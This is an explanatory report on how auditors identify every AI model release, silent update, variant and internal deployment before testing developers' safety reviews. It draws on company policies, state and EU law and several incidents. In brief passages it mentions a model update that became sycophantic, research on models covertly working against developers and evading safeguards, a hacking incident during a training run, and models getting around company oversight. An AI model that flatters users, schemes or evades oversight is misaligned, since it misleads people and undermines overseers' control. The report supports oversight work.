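# Establishing a complete list of AI model releases and internal deployments before testing safety reviews

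## What a control test needs, and how AI models reach users

Companies that develop large AI models commonly run a safety review before they release a model or use it internally. An auditor checks whether the review happens when it should and whether the reviewers follow the company's policy. The auditor takes a list of the year's launches, picks some or all of them, and looks in the files for evidence of each review: which tests the reviewers ran, what they found, who approved the launch, and when. If the list leaves out launches that nobody reviewed, the auditor won't discover that those reviews were skipped.

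### Controls, populations and deviations

In auditing, a control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as requiring a second signature on a large payment or comparing a company's cash book with its bank statement each month. The control here is the launch review, which is the developer's safety review and approval of a launch event. A launch event is any release, update, variant or internal deployment that the review is meant to cover.

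Auditors test a control's design and its operation separately. To test the design, the auditor reads the policy and asks whether the procedure would work if everyone followed it. A launch review has a weak design if it lets the product team decide for itself whether a change is big enough to need review. To test the operation, the auditor checks whether each launch in the period got the prescribed review, before the launch, from someone with the authority to stop it. A company with an excellent policy can still fail this second test, for example if managers signed the approvals the day after release.

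To test whether a control operated as prescribed, the auditor samples launch events and counts deviations. The population is every launch event in the period the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. The sampling unit is the item the auditor selects from the population, here one launch event. A deviation is a launch event for which the control did not operate as prescribed, because there was no review, the review came late, or the reviewers left out a required test. The auditor compares the deviation rate with a tolerable deviation rate, the highest rate at which he or she would still rely on the control. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator for auditors of listed companies, a reasonable tolerable rate might be 5 percent or less where the auditor wants high assurance and runs no other tests of the control, or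 10 percent or more where interviews or observation support the sample.

That standard covers audits of financial accounts, but some of its points also apply to launch reviews. A deviation need not mean harm. A payment with no evidence of approval may still be proper, and a model released without review may be safe. The release still counts as a deviation because the auditor is testing the review, not the model. The standard also covers controls that work only in combination. If keeping a risk low takes both a set of capability tests and a senior sign-off, the auditor treats the two as a single procedure, and a launch that lacks either one is a deviation.

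Under the sampling requirements of Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), an auditor who cannot carry out the planned test, or a suitable alternative test, on a selected item must treat that item as a deviation. A selected launch whose review file has been lost therefore counts against the developer, but a launch that never had a file and was left off the list does not, because the auditor cannot select it.

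### The event that leaves no file

The worked examples use one fictional developer, which sells access to its language models and also uses them in-house. Its register, the list of launch events that entered review, has 40 entries for the year.

Suppose the auditor examines all 40 files instead of a sample. Every file is in order, every approval predates its launch, and the deviation rate is zero. Suppose also that in March an engineering team connected a fine-tuned version of an unreleased model to an internal tool that writes and runs code, without telling the reviewers. Because nobody requested a review, none took place, and the deployment has no file or entry in the register. This is the failure the auditor most wants to find, but spending more time on the 40 files would not reveal it.

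This happens because the register is a by-product of the control under test, and an event gets onto it by entering review. The auditor can still find late or careless reviews there, so a team that files its paperwork a day late hurts the audit result more than a team that skips review. Skipping review also removes the event from the count, so the measured rate of unreviewed events will be at or near zero whatever the engineers did.

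The AUASB requires the auditor to select items so that each sampling unit in the population has a chance of selection, and the March deployment has none. The PCAOB says that an auditor cannot find items omitted from an account by sampling the recorded ones, and has to select from a source that includes the omissions. For instance, the auditor looks for unrecorded sales in shipping documents and for unrecorded purchases in payments the company made afterwards. This guidance covers account balances, not tests of controls, so applying it to launches is an analogy, though a close one. The counterpart of the shipping documents is an independent record of launch events, which the people who run the launch review neither create nor edit.

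A larger sample would not solve the problem either. The PCAOB separates sampling risk, which shrinks as the sample grows, from nonsampling risk, which remains even when the auditor examines every item. For example, it says that confirming recorded receivables (sums that customers owe) cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones. (An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on December 15, 2026.) The invented developer's auditor read all 40 files and so has no sampling risk, but is still wrong about the year. The register lacks completeness, which means including every item in the population.

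### From training run to user

A company could lose track of its own AI model launches because a launch can be as small as editing one line in a configuration file. Several different kinds of edit change what users get.

A model begins with a training run, which produces its weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a 2026 state law on the most powerful models, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The first phase of training, usually the longest, uses a large, varied body of data. Later rounds include fine-tuning, which continues the training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks.

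Throughout training, the software saves copies of the model's weights. Each copy, called a snapshot or checkpoint, stays fixed while training continues to change the model. One run can leave a great many snapshots, most of which nobody outside the training team ever uses. But an engineer can load almost any of them onto a server and have it answer questions. A snapshot becomes a product when somebody decides to send users to it.

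Developers also make several variants of one model by fine-tuning it for programming or for one large customer, or by compressing its weights so that it is cheaper to run. Staff may well assume that the original model's review covers these variants. Whether it does depends on the policy, and further training can change the behavior the reviewers relied on.

A customer's software requests a model by name. Some names permanently refer to one snapshot and often include a date. Others are aliases, which refer to whichever snapshot the developer currently assigns to them. If the invented developer moves an alias called "assistant-latest" from the May snapshot to the July one, every customer who uses the alias gets different weights from the next request onward, without having changed their own code. If the developer does not announce the move, the change is a silent update.

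A model's behavior can change even when its weights stay the same. A system prompt is a block of text that the developer, or a company building on its model, places before the user's first message. It sets the model's tone and specifies what to refuse and which tools it may use. An employee can rewrite it in an afternoon and change how the model behaves for everyone. The same is true of the filters that screen requests and answers, and of the list of tools the model can operate. An auditor who counted only new sets of weights would miss all these changes.

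A launch can also have several dates. In a staged rollout, the developer sends a small share of traffic to the new version, say 1 percent, watches for errors and complaints, and then increases the share, or it gives a few chosen customers access before the rest. If the approval came after the 1 percent stage but before general release, the auditor cannot tell whether the review was on time unless the policy specifies which date counts. A policy that leaves this open has a design flaw, which the auditor will find before testing whether the control operates. Some versions never get past the first stage. The developer serves them to a small share of users for a week, sees them do badly, and withdraws them without a release note.

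Last comes use inside the company, which often starts before any release. Staff put a new model to work writing code, running experiments or grading the output of other models. Here legal vocabulary can mislead. In the Illinois Act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and even that excludes access given mainly for research, development or evaluation. Yet the same Act obliges large developers to describe how they review risks before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". They must also send a state agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An auditor who built the list from the Act's definition of "deploy" would leave out uses that the Act expects the developer to manage. (When a modified model counts as a new one is a separate legal question, and it belongs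 to the work of defining the population.)

### Who audits the review

The first candidates are the company's own internal auditors. Many large companies have employees who check the work of other departments and usually report to the board, not to the managers whose work they check. They know the company's systems and have access to them, but they also depend on the company for their salaries, which is one reason to bring in outsiders.

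Both kinds of auditor appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the text is one page long, and its only suggestion on legislation is that it may make sense over time to turn the commitments into law. Under the main clauses, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company undertakes to run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check those controls, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator",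 and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", which in audit terms is a test of operation.

The signatories did not specify how to carry out such a test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing method; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards. Administration officials met the companies on December 3, 2026. According to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. Because a deviation is a departure from what the control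 prescribes, an auditor who starts in December may have to wait a month for the common minimum, and until then can only measure each company against its own policy.

OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and has linked them to its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is far more access than most outsiders get, but the assignments concern the models and their safeguards. Apollo, for example, will study whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. None of the four assignments that ITPro describes involves checking whether every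 launch in a given year went through review.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Under these laws, anyone who audits an AI developer's internal controls for compliance with state law must register with a state agency starting in 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An executive order nine days later brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

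Illinois requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* singles out the audit as the duty that the comparable California and New York laws lack. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but under the enacted text the audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* nevertheless lists audits among the measures that start in 2027. To qualify, a company must train, or start training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

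The Illinois auditor must be independent, with no financial interest on either side and no fee that depends on the result, and gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A developer may instead comply through a federal law or guidance document designated by the state agency, but the agency can designate a law or document only if it requires substantially equivalent outside audits of catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting. One candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that includes independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell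 & Moring.

The Illinois audit covers launch reviews because a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and mitigations when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. To check compliance, an auditor therefore has to know which of these decisions the developer made and find out whether the reviews took place. The Act's audit provisions contain no specific rule for identifying the decisions. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed in the report.

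## Deciding which events belong in the population

Before looking for missing launch events, the auditor needs a written rule for which changes count. Engineers at a large developer may make many changes a day that affect users, so a rule that covers every change would produce a population too large for any review team to have handled. But if the rule covers only new models with new names, a team can avoid review by calling its work an update.

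The auditor takes the rule for which events belong in the population from the developer's policy and the laws that bind the developer. If the policy leaves out system prompts, for example, an unreviewed change to a prompt points to a weakness in the policy's design and is not a deviation from the policy. Policies are often vague, so the auditor has to turn a phrase like "significant change" into criteria that can be checked against records. It is best to agree on the wording with the developer before opening the register. Otherwise both sides will know which events lack a review while they are still arguing about which events needed one.

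### Candidate events

A new model is easy to classify as an event that belongs in the population, since nobody has tested its weights before. People disagree, however, about new models that the developer considers weaker than the best one it already sells. Reviewing all of them takes time away from riskier launches, but the developer's belief that a model is weaker is only a prediction until somebody tests it.

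A new snapshot released under an existing model name gives customers different weights without their asking, which is a strong reason to count it. However, developers issue such updates often, and many change little. A policy can keep updates in the population while allowing them a shorter review.

Fine-tuned versions are harder to dismiss as minor. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning a model in one domain changes its answers in others. A version trained to write better insurance letters may therefore also refuse fewer dangerous requests. But a developer that lets customers fine-tune its models may host thousands of versions, too many to review individually. In that case the auditor can count the opening of the fine-tuning service, and any later change in what customers may train, as launch events.

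Developers make smaller versions of a model mainly through quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Neither usually makes a model more capable, which is a reason to leave these versions out of the population. The argument for counting them is that reviewers tested the original's refusals and cannot assume that the smaller version refuses as reliably.

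Reviewers may approve a strong model only on condition that filters screen its answers. If an engineer later loosens a filter, the approval loses its basis. But the people who run filters adjust them constantly, sometimes within hours of an attack, and making them wait for a review before tightening a filter would do harm. A sensible compromise is to count only the changes that weaken a safeguard, though this can be hard to apply because a retrained filter may block more requests of one kind and fewer of another.

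System prompts present the same difficulty on a larger scale. Most edits concern tone or formatting, but a single sentence can change what the model refuses. New tools are easier to judge and should normally count, because a model that could only write text and can now run code or send email poses risks that the reviewers had no reason to test for.

Changes in routing are easy to overlook. A router is software that decides which model answers a request, and Chauvin and colleagues mention that providers might switch to lighter models at busy times or serve different variants depending on the query. A routing change counts as a launch if it puts a model in front of users for whom nobody reviewed it, but sharing traffic among identical copies does not. Wider access can have the same effect without any technical change. If the reviewers approved a model for fifty vetted security researchers,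 their approval does not cover the general public. The rule should refer to new kinds of user, since counting every new customer would be unreasonable.

The list cannot include every change. Chauvin and colleagues also count new chips and new server software as changes, because they aim to detect any systematic difference in a model's output. That definition is too broad for a launch review, unless the developer has reason to think the difference affects safety.

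### Triggers in company policies

The auditor can start with developers' published policies, though some contain little about evaluation timing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveys twelve developers and lists commitments on when or how often to evaluate models in only nine of their policies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July 8) schedules most reporting by date rather than by release. The company publishes a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the risks of its models, every three to six months. A public release requires its own published analysis only if Anthropic determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. A separate trigger covers models used internally. These commitments concern publication, so they do not imply that Anthropic launches other models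 unchecked. But an auditor cannot derive a list of the year's launches from them, because Anthropic itself judges whether a release qualifies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is wider. It applies to "any new or updated deployment" with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing report on safeguards does not address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to deploy externally
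- any agentic system, meaning one that acts on its own over many steps, that substantially extends the capability frontier, including significant agents in internal use only
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, that makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable"
- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

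The wording is partly circular because staff have to judge whether a model might reach a threshold before they run the tests that would show it. An unexpected gain will be found only if somebody looks for it. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before releasing a model that reaches its "High" threshold. It adds in a footnote that models it distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from one below that threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

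OpenAI has since described a trigger that is easier to audit. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Someone moves the model to that stage on a particular day, regardless of the model's capabilities. However, this trigger misses updates to a model already in external use, because they don't move it to a new stage.

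Training runs may also come to require safety reviews. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. If this becomes policy, an auditor will need a list of training runs as well as launches.

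### Triggers in law

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier models, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the text of New York's RAISE Act as substantially identical to California's, so an auditor in New York faces much the same uncertainty. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also found that, for reporting on internal use, neither law defines which changes to a system require an updated disclosure between the periodic reports.

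In the European Union, developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but, as Kwon and Casper point out, developers decide what is material. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the California and EU rules, says OpenAI will update a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

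OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. Releasing an updated model may lead to a lighter evaluation instead of a full one.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are the only text here that sets a numerical threshold for modifications. A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. This threshold is meant to determine which company bears the legal duties, so it doesn't tell an auditor which events to count, even though it leaves little to judgment. Under the same guidelines,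 a developer's later work on its own model is part of that model's life cycle and does not create a new one. The threshold also excludes changes that need almost no computing power, such as a new system prompt.

### One change under several rules

Suppose a developer releases a model in January after a full review, and in June allows customers to fine-tune it. The developer's own weights stay the same. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "enabling finetuning" as an example of a significant change in deployment conditions, so the June change is an obvious candidate for inclusion under that framework. Anthropic's trigger for a separate analysis would probably not apply, since the model is no more capable than in January. In California, the developer could argue that it has not deployed a modified version of the model. Under the EU Code, it would have to consider whether the new use materially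 increases the risk.

Even one company's documents can disagree. If OpenAI publicly released a cheaper, quantized copy of a model below the High threshold, the footnote in the Preparedness Framework would ordinarily require no additional safety measures, but the stages in the November post suggest that the copy would need a safety review before it leaves the company. OpenAI also acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the Frontier Governance Framework depends on legal thresholds of computing power.

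An auditor who reports that every launch event went through review must therefore also state which text defined those events. If several texts apply, the auditor can save work by making one broad list of changes and marking which texts cover each change, then drawing a separate population from it for each conclusion.

### Cases in which inclusion was the issue

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account, describes the checks the update had gone through, including automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts and a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the evaluations and the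 trial looked good.

This event bears on the inclusion rule, although it was not a completeness failure, since an auditor would have found a file for it. OpenAI underestimated the update's importance in advance. It expected a fairly subtle change and so did not actively announce it. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. A policy that let teams exempt such changes one at a time might have let the combination through without review. A good rule therefore compares each change with the last version that passed review, rather than with the version immediately before it.

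OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card, the document where it usually publishes a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. The next day OpenAI issued the current version of its Preparedness Framework, which lists "every frontier model" for external release as the first example of what it covers. OpenAI decided what the public got to see by deciding whether its own model counted as "frontier", though the missing card does not prove that it skipped the tests.

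The disputed changes to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, involved no new model. Chauvin and colleagues report three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran with a modified system prompt for users of X. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In the May incident, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change and circumvented its review process for prompts. By that account, the change belonged in the population and had no review, so it counts as a deviation under xAI's own policy.

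The last case concerns the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up to approve releases of their most capable models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it. The test reached only a small number of users, so a rule based on general release would leave it out.

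Keach Hagey reported two further disputes in The Wall Street Journal in 2025. By her account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, found that it had approved only one. Altman later told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the safety board. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he replied that he had not said so. These are a journalist's reconstructions of private conversations, and an auditor could not rely on them. A written exemption with a name and date would have quickly settled the GPT-4 Turbo question.

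### Exemption decisions as a second population

When a rule leaves room for judgment, someone will decide that some changes need no review. This is the easiest way for a team in a hurry to avoid review, and it doesn't require breaking a rule. An auditor who tests only the launches that went through review will miss these decisions, so the auditor has to test them as a separate population.

The auditor should keep launches and exempted changes in separate populations because they concern different controls. A launch review determines whether a model is safe enough to use, while an exemption decision determines only whether a review is necessary. Combining the populations also distorts the result. If a company reviewed 20 launches and completed 4 of the reviews late, its deviation rate is 20 percent. Adding 180 routine changes that the company properly exempted lowers the rate to 2 percent,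 even though the same 4 reviews were late.

For each exemption, the auditor checks who made the decision, whether that person was independent of the team making the change, whether they decided before the launch, and whether the policy allows the stated reason. The auditor then checks whether the reason was true. Some reasons are easy to verify afterwards. If a developer skips an update to its safety report because it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, the auditor can look up whether it did. A claim of "no significant increase in capability" is harder to verify, and the auditor should ask what evidence the decision-maker had at the time.

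At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, so records of them should exist. However, a team that sees nothing unclear about its own model has no reason to ask the group, and its decision may be recorded only in a chat message or not at all. The list of exemptions can therefore be incomplete, just as the register can. If the policy covers a type of change and the auditor finds neither a review nor an exemption for a change of that type, the change counts as a launch event without a review.

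Anthropic's policy raises a related problem because it requires a separate analysis when "we determine" that a model is significantly more capable. Under a literal reading, the company cannot miss the deadline for an analysis if nobody makes that determination. Anthropic commits to commissioning an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers procedure, not substantive outcomes, but the reviewer could still ask for a dated determination for every release, including those judged not significantly more capable.

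### Six events at the invented developer

The invented developer's policy requires review of "new models and significant changes". Before opening the register, its auditor and the company agree on what this means. A change is a launch event if, compared with the last version that passed review, it does any of the following for any group of users, including staff:

- serves them weights that the reviewers have not examined
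- removes or weakens a safeguard, including instructions in the system prompt about what to refuse
- gives the model a tool or a permission that it did not have
- makes the model available, through routing or wider access, to a kind of user that the review did not consider

Any other change to weights, prompts, filters, tools, routing or access needs a written exemption, signed by someone outside the responsible team before the change takes effect. One exemption may cover a class of changes, such as spelling corrections in prompts. The rule does not cover changes to hardware and server software. The auditor applies the rule to six events.

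| Event | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In March, engineers connect a fine-tuned version of an unreleased model to an internal tool that writes and runs code | Launch event | Staff receive weights that nobody reviewed, and the model can run code |
| The developer moves the alias "assistant-latest" from the May snapshot to the July one | Launch event, unless the July snapshot has already passed review for the same users | Customers receive different weights under the same name |
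| A team loosens the filter for one large customer and exempts the change because it affects nobody else | Launch event; the exemption is invalid | The change weakens a safeguard, and the rule has no exception for single customers |
| An employee rewrites the system prompt to make answers shorter | Exemption decision | The edit leaves refusals and tools alone, but somebody has to confirm this in writing |
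| The developer moves a model to new chips | Neither | The rule excludes hardware |
| A compressed version gets 1 percent of traffic on December 29 and all of it on January 6 | Launch event | The reviewers examined only the uncompressed weights; the year depends on which date counts |

The rule lets the auditor settle most cases by comparing two configurations, without knowing how dangerous the model is. A test of "significantly more capable" would not allow that. Some cases still require judgment, such as whether a customer is of a new kind or whether a rewritten instruction weakens a refusal.

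### Period and cut-off date

The auditor also has to set the period, which here is the calendar year, to match an annual audit. A shorter period would contain fewer events to test, while a longer one would span more versions of the policy. Even a single year can span several. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and the first of them replaced a version from May 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra neared the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The auditor should judge each event by the version in force on the day it happened, and so needs a dated copy of every version.

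In financial auditing, cut-off means recording each transaction in the right year. For launches, it depends on which of several dates counts. The invented developer's auditor uses first exposure, the day when the first user outside the team that built the version could receive its answers. The compressed version therefore belongs to the old year, even though 99 percent of the traffic reached it only in January. If the register used general release, the launch would belong to the new year. If the company switched from general release to first exposure at the turn of the year, the launch would be missing from both years' lists. The auditor reads the records for a few weeks on both sides of December 31 to catch such cases.

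A list of the models in service on a given date can't replace a list of the year's events, because it can miss short-lived releases. Anthropic's Risk Reports, for instance, cover all models in public use on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. A minor model that the company released and withdrew between two coverage dates would not have to appear in either report. A list of this kind could also miss a version that the invented developer tried on 1 percent of its traffic for a week in August.

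Finally, the auditor needs a date for closing the records. Some December entries will properly arrive in January, so closing the list on New Year's Eve would make late entries look like missing ones. But leaving it open gives the company time to fill in launches it forgot to review. The auditor can therefore copy the register on the first working day of January and again several weeks later. Entries for the old year that appear only in the second copy stay in the population, and the auditor asks when the review took place and why the entry was late.

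## Finding internal deployments

A developer's release calendar lists the models it has announced to customers. An auditor who relied on the calendar would misdate many internal deployments, because staff usually get a model before customers do, and would miss others because some models never reach customers.

### Weeks or months before the announcement

Drawing on Anthropic's own documents, Delaney and colleagues report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack capabilities, was available inside the company from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on April 7, and released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*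 (2026), the claims in Anthropic's risk report for February cover only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so the report gave no assurance about Mythos Preview.

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release. The internal period may be getting shorter. METR had access to GPT-5 for only three weeks before the public did, though OpenAI may have tested the model for longer. Other systems are never released, such as TestGen-LLM, a code-writing system that Meta deployed only internally, for Instagram and Facebook.

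The calendar can also put an event in the wrong audit year, for example if staff start using a model in December and the company announces it in January.

### Competing definitions

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use almost the same words, and Meta's safety framework refers to models that only its own personnel can use. This definition suits people who worry about systems that no outsider can examine, but it stops covering a model as soon as customers get access, even if staff still use the model for the company's most sensitive work.

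Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject "exclusively" for this reason. They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. The privileged tasks they list are AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure. They argue that for most purposes, how much the model may do without supervision and what would stop it if it misbehaved matter, and whether the public can use the same model does not. They propose the separate term "unreleased models" for models that nobody outside the developer can use.

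This definition also has a gap. A company might use an unreleased model to analyze its users' private data and decide what to show them. Kwon and Casper regard this as a high-stakes use, but it isn't on the list of privileged tasks. Charnock and colleagues expect the gap to be small because unreleased models are very likely to do privileged work as well. That guess is reasonable for the strongest models, but less so for a specialized model that one department uses.

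Delaney and colleagues take a middle course. They include all unreleased models, and also released ones if the internal version has enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The definitions give different answers in ordinary cases:

| Case | Stix and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model drafts contracts for the legal department | Included | Left out | Included |
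| A released model, with the same safeguards and access that customers get, helps staff write training code | Left out | Included | Left out |
| Staff do safety research with a version of a released model that never refuses | Included, if the version counts as a separate system | Included | Included |
| A few outside partners get a model that staff already use for AI research | Left out on a strict reading | Included | Included if it still counts as unreleased, or if staff have a stronger or less restricted version |

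Mythos Preview fits the last row. On a strict reading of "exclusively", it stopped being an internal deployment when the partners got access in April.

An auditor looking for missing events does best to search under all the definitions and apply the agreed inclusion rule to the finds afterwards.

### Unrestricted variants, evaluations and training runs

Developers often keep versions of a model that they would not sell. A helpful-only model complies with every request, including harmful ones, because it has not been trained to refuse. Researchers use such models to measure what a system can do when it doesn't refuse. Delaney and colleagues describe helpful-only snapshots of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had during training. Anthropic used one in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols. Staff also experiment with base models, which have had only the first phase of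 training.

A review of the standard model reveals little about variants with safeguards removed. Under the invented developer's rule, giving staff a helpful-only version counts as a separate launch event because it removes a safeguard. The auditor should ask for a list of all variants by snapshot, since restricted and unrestricted versions often share a product name.

It can also be hard to decide whether a model under evaluation counts as deployed. A safety review relies on test results, so somebody has to use the model before the review is finished. If every use by an evaluator counted as a deployment, every review would be late. But people can also do ordinary work with a model and call it evaluation. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, that it deployed several snapshots "for provisional internal use and evaluation, with increasingly broad uptake".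 An auditor could not tell from that description which snapshots people were testing and which they were relying on.

The invented developer can solve this with a written exemption for evaluations. The exemption covers named evaluators who use the model only for testing, in an isolated environment, until a fixed end date. If an evaluator uses the model to fix production code, the exemption no longer applies and that use counts as a deployment.

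Training runs need their own list. During reinforcement learning, a developer may let the model run code or operate other software so that it learns to carry out long tasks. The model can then act on real computers even though it has no users. Because the invented developer's rule refers to users, it does not count such a run as a launch event. Some serious incidents of 2026, including the OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident named in METR's *Featured Research*, arose in evaluations and training runs, which a list of launches would omit. The auditor can therefore ask for a list of every run in which the model had tools, with dates and permissions, and keep it separate from the population of launches.

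### What the law asks about internal use

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. As in Illinois, they must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house and send the state regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. The summaries are confidential. Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. New York's RAISE Act adds a requirement that large developers register with the state and renew every two years.

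According to Pistillo, whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal use is still an open question. The Act may apply because its definition of "putting into service" covers supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". However, it exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system enters service. Pistillo concludes that internal deployment could fall under the Act unless the research exemption applies. Kwon and Casper add that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify for the exemption.

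Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must describe in their model reports how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also assess risks throughout a model's life and continue developing it only if they judge the risks acceptable. This second duty could apply to training runs as well as deployments.

Kwon and Casper find three kinds of gap in these rules. The first is unclear scope, because neither California nor New York defines "extensively". A developer cannot tell from the law whether it depends on the number of users, the volume of work or how far the company relies on the results. The second is that the rules suit products that change in distinct versions, while an internal system can change gradually as engineers retrain it on company code, connect it to other systems and make several variants of it. It can go from experiment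 to daily use without any single moment that counts as its deployment.

Regulators still have limited information about internal models, which users, journalists and outside researchers cannot examine as they can public ones. The quarterly summaries in California and New York do not include the underlying test data, and neither state's law provides an independent way to check them. New York's register identifies developers but not their internal systems. The EU Code requires a detailed model report only when a developer places a model on the market, so for purely internal systems, regulators mostly receive a general description of the developer's procedures.

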